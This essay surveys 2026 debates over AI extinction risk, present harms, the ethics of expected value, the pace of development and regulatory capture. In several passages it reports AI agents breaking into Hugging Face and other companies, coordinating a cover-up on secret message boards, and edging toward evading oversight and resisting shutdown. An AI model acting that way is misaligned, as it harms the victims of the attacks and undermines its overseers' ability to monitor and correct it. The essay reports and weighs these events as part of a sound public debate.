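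The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that both men were sincere but wrote that Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. According to the AI Now Institute, she also told *Nature* that she worries much more about unreliable AI where a mistake can kill someone, and called the extinction warnings "fear-mongering".

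Ball is right that a number with no method behind it is weak evidence, but that applies to 0.01 percent as much as to 10 percent, so his objection supports uncertainty more than reassurance. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Most were academics with no company affiliation, so the belief isn't confined to the industry, though this doesn't show that their estimates are accurate. Their figure also covers more than extinction, and Alexander gives no time frame for it, whereas Hubinger's was for the next decade.

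Estimates vary so much partly because the usual argument has several steps. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a sceptical paper, examines three: AI rapidly improves itself, it becomes superintelligent, and its aims turn out to be lethal. If each step has an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is about 51 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, it is 0.8 percent, so a fourfold difference on each step produces a 64-fold difference in the result. New evidence often bears on only one step. For example, METR's finding about a year after the paper that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research makes the first step more believable but has little bearing on the third.

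*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes an objection like Khlaaf's from outside the ethics camp. It argues that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. The essay criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), for asking readers to trust a theory over this evidence.

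Futrelle (2026) replied in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, that events had made the sceptics' position outdated. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had hacked four companies, and Meta that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had hit RubyGems, a store of code that programmers across the industry use. Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the Hugging Face break-in and planned a cover-up on secret message boards. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

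Khlaaf attributes the same incident to OpenAI's carelessness. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that basic engineering would have prevented it, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models look powerful. Ball adds, citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention.

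Futrelle and Khlaaf can both be right. A catastrophe of this kind would need a model that does dangerous things when it gets the chance and a developer that gives it the chance, and the summer's events made both more plausible. Hacking a website is still far from causing extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would first have to get much better at: planning alone over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents did several of these to a limited extent. If staff had noticed and tried but failed to switch them off, carelessness would no longer be enough to explain what happened.

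Better evidence might not settle the matter for Ball, who wrote in October in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real argument against the warnings is about their framing, not the probabilities.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American in 2023 that talk of catastrophic harms crowds out attention to present ones. Bender repeated the claim to the BBC in May 2026. She said companies tell the public to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited workers, as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued in September that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore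 data centres and AI weapons.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how significant they would be.

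The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
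| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 are statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The −0.42, the only result that suggests distraction, narrowly missed significance. It did not reappear in Study 3, which is stronger evidence on this point because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. People in all the groups also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

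Hoes and Gilardi tested what people think after reading one kind of story, and reading about extinction didn't seem to make them care less about discrimination or job losses. But critics also worry about the stories people never get to read. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may have dropped one about discrimination to make room, so its readers miss what that story would have taught them. The study also doesn't test how people choose between the two dangers, as a legislative committee with one free afternoon must, because participants can rate both at 9 out of 10.

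*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It takes the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

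For institutions, whether attention to catastrophic harms reduces attention to present ones depends largely on whether the total time spent on AI grows. A committee might spend ten days a year on AI, eight of them on present harms. If a panic about extinction leads it to spend twenty days, ten of them on present harms, their share falls from 80 percent to 50 percent, but they get two more days than before. If the committee can't find more than ten days, the same 50 percent share means five days on present harms, three fewer than before. In the twenty-day case, a critic who looks at the share and a defender who looks at the number of days could disagree while accepting all the same facts.

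The little evidence there is points both ways. On 14 September 2026, at the height of the panic, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which is about present harms and asks the government for immediate action. The inquiry must have begun before Coxon resigned, so the report shows only that the panic didn't stop it. According to the AI Now Institute, Amba Kak, who helps to lead it, said that the uproar had opened a "really important policy opportunity". The institute is one of the organisations that object most to the talk of extinction.

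The critics' best example is probably the draft Great American AI Act, which would give up state consumer protections in exchange for audits of frontier developers. That bargain directly trades protection from present harms for action on catastrophic ones. But Republicans had been trying to override state laws anyway, so fear of catastrophe may explain only why the draft includes audits, not why it overrides those laws.

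*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions the causal story in one version of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In that version, the talk creates hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment then caused the worry. It accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms.

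Coxon's resignation was sudden and had nothing to do with the politics of discrimination or fraud, so researchers could learn more by counting the committee hearings, grants and enforcement staff devoted to present harms in the months before and after it. A fall in these numbers would be the first good evidence of crowding out in institutions.

### What the public worries about

Polls don't suggest that concern about extinction has replaced other worries about AI. In Seismic Foundation research reported in April by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation is made up of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety and would presumably have preferred the opposite result. The ranking predates September, so it may have changed. It also doesn't measure how far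 apart the worries are, and someone may rank extinction last and still be very concerned about it.

In Study 3 by Hoes and Gilardi, people thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones but rated their impact about the same. This could mean that the public disagrees with safety advocates mainly about how likely existential harms are. But it is strange to rate the end of humanity about as significant as biased software, and the similar ratings may result from the scale, since a person who gives misinformation an 8 can't give extinction an 800.

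### Expected value and future people

An invented example illustrates the ethical disagreement. A developer has one spare team, which could either fix a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or reduce the risk from biological weapons. Fixing the chatbot would save 200 lives for certain. The biological weapons work would remove a hundredth of the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. If that chance is 1 percent, this work would save 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 lives on average. Anyone who goes by expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, will choose the biological weapons work.

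*Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. The paper defends this view against a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

Counting future people makes the estimated toll of a catastrophe far larger. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that at least 10^16 people could still live on Earth. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at one in ten. He also gave reasons that don't rely on counting future people, such as what humanity owes to earlier generations. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms,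 defines longtermism as the idea that the far-future effects of actions should dominate decisions. Far-future effects do dominate with figures like Bostrom's, because almost any probability above zero outweighs a present harm.

David Thorstad found a weakness in this argument in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose each century that humanity survives has a value of 1, and each century carries a 20 percent chance of extinction. The expected value of the future is then only 4, because humanity probably won't last long. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, raises that value to 0.82 × (1 + 4) = 4.1. If the risk is 2 percent a century, the expected value is 49, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises it to 0.982 × (1 + 49) = 49.1. The gain is 0.1 in both cases. Someone who thinks the risk is high in every century therefore has no more reason to reduce it now than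 an optimist has.

The usual reply is that the danger is high now and will fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few decades. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, the same cut is worth 20 centuries, 200 times as much. So even this philosophical dispute depends partly on a forecast of whether AI will stay dangerous once people have learned to control it. Thorstad's smaller figure, a tenth of a century of human life, is still worth far more than most things a government does.

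These arguments matter less than they did, because the people now warning of catastrophic harms expect them soon. If Hubinger is right, most of the victims would be people alive today, including those AI is already harming, so his position doesn't depend on special concern for the far future.

Some advocates go beyond expected-value arguments. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center in January 2026, argued that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". But if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that those efforts will matter. And helping a worker who has lost her job because of a faulty algorithm does her good now, even if humanity goes extinct in 2035.

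### Certainty and justice

Some people would assign the developer's team to the chatbot even though they accept all the numbers. One reason is that the 200 people will die without help, whereas the other job does very little for any single person. If the catastrophe would kill people at random from a population of 8 billion, the team's work lowers each person's risk of death by about one in 8 million, so nobody's complaint would be as strong as that of a person facing certain death.

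This argument also depends on the odds. If there is a 10 percent chance of extinction and the team can remove a hundredth of that risk, each person's risk falls by one in 1,000. That is a serious benefit to everyone, so the 200 no longer have such an obvious advantage.

Justice is another reason to address present harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI's risks are especially acute for already disadvantaged groups. It heard about prison systems that profile inmates in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, software that flagged workers for discipline without good cause, and sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. The people who bear these harms seldom profit from the technology. A company that has wronged someone also owes them a remedy, and its efforts to prevent something worse don't reduce that obligation.

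*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the argument to poorer countries. It quotes an earlier complaint by one of its authors that rich countries' focus on existential risk means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It questions who decided that existential risk comes first, without dismissing the risk itself. It also argues that the usual lists of immediate harms fit poorer countries badly, so replacing one Western list with another wouldn't meet its objection.

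A safety advocate can reply that catastrophes are unjust too. A pandemic started with AI's help would probably kill more people in countries with few hospitals, and none of them would have had a say in building the model. This is a good reply to the claim that only present harms raise questions of justice, but it doesn't remove the obligation to people whom AI has already harmed.

### Different reasons for the same verdict

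Three people might judge the developer's choice like this:

| | Chance of catastrophe | Weight on each life the catastrophe would take | Score for biological weapons | Score for the chatbot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocate | 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | Biological weapons |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 200 | Chatbot |
| Believer in the priority of certain victims | 1% | 0.1 | 100 | 200 | Chatbot |

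As in the earlier worked example, an unusual belief and an unusual weight lead to the same scores. Only the sceptic would change her choice if good evidence put the chance at 1 percent.

Asking the two critics about a danger whose probability they agree on might show whether their values differ. Both might accept an official estimate of the chance of a natural pandemic. If the sceptic would then move money from today's hospital patients to pandemic prevention, and the other critic would not, their values differ. The test is imperfect because either critic might trust health officials more than AI companies, but it would be more informative than another article about the probability of an AI catastrophe. It also works on safety advocates. An advocate who thinks an AI catastrophe is important but cares little about equally likely pandemics may be motivated by something other than expected value.

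### What broader frameworks could cover

A framework limited to catastrophic harms is easiest to defend if a catastrophe is reasonably likely and someone else deals with other harms. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a company that applies its framework faithfully may catch other problems too, because it has to test for misuse and for bad effects on people. But a company could also broaden its framework to cover more than catastrophic harms.

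Safety advocates' own concerns provide one argument for addressing present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms can worsen existential risks from other sources. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe official information would cope badly with a pandemic. An ethics critic would probably find this reason grudging, since it justifies protecting people from disinformation only as far as that helps prevent a catastrophe.

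A more practical difficulty is that frameworks rely on tests of what a model can do, and many present harms don't come from a model's capabilities:

| Present harm | Could a developer test for it before release? |
|---|---|
| Sexualised deepfakes | Yes, by trying to make the model produce them |
| Unfair profiling of prisoners or workers | Partly, because the result depends on the user's data and decisions |
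| Face recognition in public without consent | No, the harm lies in the decision to use it there |
| Exploited labour and environmental damage | No, building and running the model causes them |

Companies could add the first kind of harm to their frameworks immediately. To cover the second, they would have to keep checking how customers use their systems and accept some responsibility for the results. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The last two kinds need decisions by legislatures, employers and planning authorities, which no capability threshold can replace. The Federation of American Scientists similarly calls unilateral commitments "poor tools" for harms that build up from many companies' systems at once.

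Merely adding a harm to a framework's list of risks may achieve little. Cohere's framework already lists unlawful discrimination, and Stelling and colleagues graded it last.

Whether broader frameworks would satisfy the critics depends on which of the three claims they hold. A critic who thinks catastrophe improbable would welcome the additions but still regard the rest of the document as wasted effort. One who worries about crowding out would want to know whether the company had hired more people or given the same people more work. One who puts existing victims first would want them to have remedies they could enforce, which a voluntary document doesn't give them. Khlaaf would be hard to satisfy on any of these grounds, because she also objects to self-regulation itself. In *Nature* she called for independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as in aviation and banking.

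Broader frameworks might also lose the support of some safety advocates, who would fear that the most dangerous capabilities would get less attention. Developers could address this fear and the worry about crowding out by publishing how many staff work on each kind of harm and how those numbers change when they revise a framework.

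## How much speed is worth

Safety advocates and ethics critics both worry about the people AI might hurt, while accelerationists worry about the people who will die because AI came too late to help them.

### The case against waiting

In his 2023 manifesto, quoted by TechRadar, Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, and calls the deaths that result from preventing such AI "a form of murder". According to Fortune (2023), he also believes that free markets can lift people out of poverty, that markets and innovation feed an endless upward spiral, and that AI can create work by expanding what people can do. On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto, so he presumably still holds these views.

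Politicians more often argue that rivals won't wait. In September 2026 Amodei said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. A day later a reporter asked Trump about it. According to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said winning would help deal with the risks.

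How much speed is worth is partly a factual question. Nobody knows how many lives advanced AI would save, or how much of the benefit a given delay would postpone. Delaying a model by a month need not delay a cure by a month. If promising drugs are already waiting for clinical trials, finding another a month later may not delay any treatment. Fortune (2023) asked in reply to the manifesto whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Few people do, but it is hard to slow only the dangerous uses. Scientists use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so a slowdown at the frontier would affect them too.

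### Whether a pause would hand China the lead

How damaging a pause would be depends on how long it lasts and how large the lead is. Suppose, as an invented example, that American developers are six months ahead. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a two-month pause would leave the Americans four months ahead, and a one-year pause would leave them six months behind. If Chinese developers partly rely on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the pause would do less damage.

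China's intentions are also uncertain. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, points out that China is pursuing its own AI governance while Congress remains divided. That makes it harder to describe China as an unrestrained rival, but a government can regulate AI at home and still refuse to limit the pace of development.

One can test whether someone's objection to a slowdown depends on facts about China by asking whether he would accept a slowdown that China had joined and that inspectors could verify. Someone who cares mainly about the race should accept it, but Andreessen should object, because patients in both countries would still be waiting for cures.

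People who agree about China's behaviour may still disagree about what to risk to stay ahead. Suppose racing raises the chance of human extinction from 2 to 4 percent but lowers the chance of Chinese dominance from 50 to 20 percent. Racing then adds 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction and takes 30 off the risk of dominance, so it makes sense only for someone who thinks Chinese dominance is at least a fifteenth as bad as extinction. That is a value judgment, which intelligence about Chinese data centres won't settle.

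### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones worked out how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. His answer depends heavily on how much people who already have plenty benefit from extra wealth.

Economists represent how good a year of life is by a number called utility. In Jones's model it depends on consumption, c, which is what a person spends on goods and services in a year:

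**u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)**, or **ū + log c** if γ = 1

Death has a utility of 0, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The coefficient of risk aversion, γ, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and utility never rises above ū.

Jones sets ū from what Americans appear to think their lives are worth. A typical estimate is about $250,000 for a year of life, roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. If average consumption today is set to 1 and γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. A year of life is then worth 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 at double that, and 7 at infinite consumption. Even unlimited growth in consumption would therefore add at most one unit a year, compared with the six that would be lost to extinction.

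In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a constant risk of killing everyone. He made up the risk figures for illustration. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if the growth exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, which is six times a year's consumption. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the expected loss is 6 percent of a year's consumption, less than the 10 percent gain, so people should go ahead. At 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent, so they should never start.

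Even at 1 percent, they should eventually stop, because a year of life becomes worth more as people get richer. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If γ is 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk has reached about one in three. If γ is 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57 percent and the total risk has reached 4 percent.

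Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently speeds up growth. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, including in cases where AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
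|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, partly because ordinary growth would eventually bring most of the same gain in utility. Longer life justifies much more risk, because it adds years instead of improving years that are already good. So the accelerationist's argument about cures is much stronger than his argument about abundance, but it depends on the factual claim that AI will greatly extend life.

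Economists can estimate γ from how people save, insure themselves and gamble, so choosing it isn't purely a matter of values. But it is a value judgement to treat the average person's appetite for risk as permission to risk everyone's life, including the lives of people who would refuse. Jones notes that rich and poor people should accept different levels of risk. In his first model, with γ at 2, an American with average consumption should accept a risk of up to 1.7 percent a year. The limit is 4 percent for someone with half the average consumption and about 0.8 percent for someone with twice the average.

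These figures come from comparing the use of AI with never using it, whereas a safety framework usually only delays a model. Someone who would accept a 4 percent risk to avoid losing AI forever should accept a far smaller risk to avoid a three-month delay. Jones says it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk.

### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom has examined delay from two moral standpoints, which give very different answers. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If humanity could settle the nearby galaxies, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even on his most conservative estimate. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small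 share of the future. If the future lasts a billion years, starting ten million years late loses 1 percent of it, the same as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction.

Even then, Bostrom noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people should give more weight to speed, because they might die before the benefits arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) develops this point and considers only people now alive. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within decades. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching it lengthens the average life as long as the chance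 that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, which is more than the 40 they have now.

The 97 percent limit depends on generous assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. If people instead valued each year 3 percent less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, his formulas would lower the limit from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

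He then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the danger. Suppose launching today would carry a 50 percent risk. The best wait depends on how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year:

| Risk removed each year | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | Now |
| 10% | In about 9 years |
| 50% | In about 4 years |
| 90% | In less than 2 years |

Waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents if progress in reducing the risk is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if progress is very fast. In the model, when progress is 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is while the risk is still about 19 percent.

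The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. To give people an average of 40 more years, it uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year from the start. But the current 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8 percent of the world's population each year. At that rate, the best wait in the 10 percent case would be about 20 years instead of 9. The true answer is probably in between, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

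How long a delay is justified also depends on whose lives count. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, that would justify a delay of about 15 months, even if superintelligence would immediately end all other deaths. Bostrom's 2003 argument, which counts everyone who might ever live, would justify a delay of more than ten million years for the same reduction in risk.

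Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters, because researchers learn most about a system's safety once they have the system itself. He recommends moving quickly until it exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A framework that holds back a finished model until it passes its tests fits this advice better than a general halt to research. But Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

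He lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause later, move the work to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. A leading developer that gives up part of its lead avoids many of these dangers, but he thinks any company's lead is now only a few months. He also considers a limited deal in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

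The mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that the paper considers only people alive today, and points out that it sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk of doom. The paper's arithmetic also treats a 90 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 90 percent of people, which would justify killing nine people in ten so that the tenth could live for 1,400 years. Jones's model equates the two risks as well, though he acknowledges that many people would not.

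Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he added that he had left out future generations' interests and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. An accelerationist who cites the 97 percent figure as Bostrom's conclusion about AI policy is misusing it.

### What AI companies' employees asked for

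On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,171 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, Anca Dragan of Google and Shengjia Zhao of Meta. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

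According to the statement, society may need the option to buy time, but the technical and political means to do so don't yet exist. The statement does not call for a slowdown now, so a person who thinks today's pace is right could sign it to make slowing down possible later. An accelerationist could reply that a government able to slow AI development will do so, perhaps too early, which is one of the dangers on Bostrom's list.

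The signatories agree with Trump on one point, that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. He concludes that America has to win, but the signatories think everyone needs a way to slow down together. Some of them wouldn't wait for the US government to act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like the labs to voluntarily start designing ways to coordinate a slowdown.

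The names show that people who know the technology well take the danger seriously, even though most of them would lose money from a slowdown. But the signatories were self-selected, so the statement doesn't show what share of AI employees agree with it. It also can't show how much delay they would accept.

### What "too fast" means in a poll

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC survey of a representative sample of 2,140 US adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was developing too fast.

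Earlier polls found much the same. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent of respondents said "too quickly" and 2 percent said "too slowly". In a May poll reported by YouGov (2026), 71 percent said "too fast". The September panic about extinction therefore doesn't seem to have changed overall opinion much, though the polls are hard to compare because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure.

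Hardly anyone in these polls wants AI to go faster, which is a problem for accelerationists who want public support. But we can learn little about people's values from their answer that the pace is too fast, because the pace a person prefers depends on how dangerous she thinks AI is, how much good she expects from it and how she weighs the two.

Jones's figures can illustrate this. Take three invented respondents who expect AI to bring 10 percent growth but no longer lives, and who say "too fast" if the risk is higher than they would accept:

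| Respondent | Risk aversion (γ) | Chance she gives to extinction | Highest risk she would accept | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3% | 4.9% | Not too fast |
| Beth | 3 | 3% | 1.9% | Too fast |
| Carla | 2 | 10% | 4.9% | Too fast |

A pollster who recorded only the three answers would not learn what would change them. Beth and Carla agree, but only Carla would change her answer if good evidence put the risk at 3 percent. If all three came to believe that AI would double life expectancy, none would say "too fast", because each would then accept a risk of more than 25 percent.

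Real respondents aren't thinking only about extinction either. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who mainly feared that self-driving trucks would take his job, and a teacher in Utah who worried about children and privacy. A retraining programme might reassure the truck driver without making AI any slower or safer.

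Bostrom's argument suggests that older people should favor speed more, since they have less time to wait. The AP-NORC poll is consistent with this, as people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people over 60. But in YouGov's poll from late May, 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. Bostrom warns that what people say they want may not match their interests, for instance because a grandmother also cares about her grandchildren.

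The AP-NORC poll's questions about priorities come closer to measuring values. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Roughly half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Republicans and Democrats differed more over China than over human control. But respondents could rate every goal as very important, so even these answers don't show what they would give up.

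In a better survey, people would estimate how likely a catastrophe is, then say whether they would slow AI down if the chance were 1 percent or 10 percent. They would answer again assuming that slowing down delayed a cancer treatment by two years, and once more assuming that China had agreed to slow down too. If someone's answer changed only when China joined, their objection to a slowdown would be mainly about the race with China.

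## Distrust of corporate power and the shared charge of capture

People who agree on how fast AI should advance can still disagree about who should set the pace. In September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies and governments slow AI down together. Within days, both critics who reject a government approval process and critics who want tougher state enforcement warned of regulatory capture, in which rules or oversight serve the regulated companies instead of the public.

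### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, because a government can pay it subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or support prices. Each firm gains enough to make lobbying worthwhile, while each voter loses too little to fight it. In the 1930s, for example, American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks threatened railways less.

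Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that people had since come to allege capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask an accuser to do three things:

- describe the public interest in a way that others can dispute
- show that the rules moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it

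A company's gain from a rule isn't enough to show capture. Airlines profit from rules that prevent crashes, because people who feel safe buy tickets, but passengers benefit from those rules too.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a rule does less good than it should but is still better than nothing, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely different one. A critic who proves only weak capture has given a reason to improve the rule, but not to oppose it.

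Their test starts with a value judgement, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Suppose a law delays new models by three months, requires no protection against discrimination, and suits the largest developers. An accelerationist may call it capture because patients wait longer for cures, and an ethics critic may call it capture because it ignores people whom AI is already hurting. A safety advocate may think it serves the public well. All three could agree on who lobbied for the law and what it does, and still disagree about whether it was capture.

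### Expecting abuse and objecting to power

Someone may distrust corporate power because she expects companies to misuse it, or because she thinks they shouldn't have it even if they use it well. To find out which, she can imagine that inspectors with full access watch a developer for ten years and find that it delayed every dangerous model and followed every rule. This record should make her trust the company more if she only expected misuse, but it won't answer an objection to the power itself, since the company could still change its mind and nobody could stop it.

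The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a principle of this kind in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave's comfort depends on the master's goodwill. On this view, a developer that can rewrite its own framework has too much power over everyone its models could harm, even if it has written the framework wisely so far. Those people need some way to challenge its decisions about the framework and get them reversed.

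But the principle leaves open who should have the power instead. A government agency can also act arbitrarily, so people who share the objection may want opposite policies. Some want a public authority that answers to voters and courts, while others would rather divide power among competing companies. The economist Tyler Cowen leans towards competition. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), he hopes that all the leading developers will roughly tie for first place.

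### Three proposals for pacing AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI is increasingly building its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023. He proposes three steps:

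1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess the training process as well as finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult.
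3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

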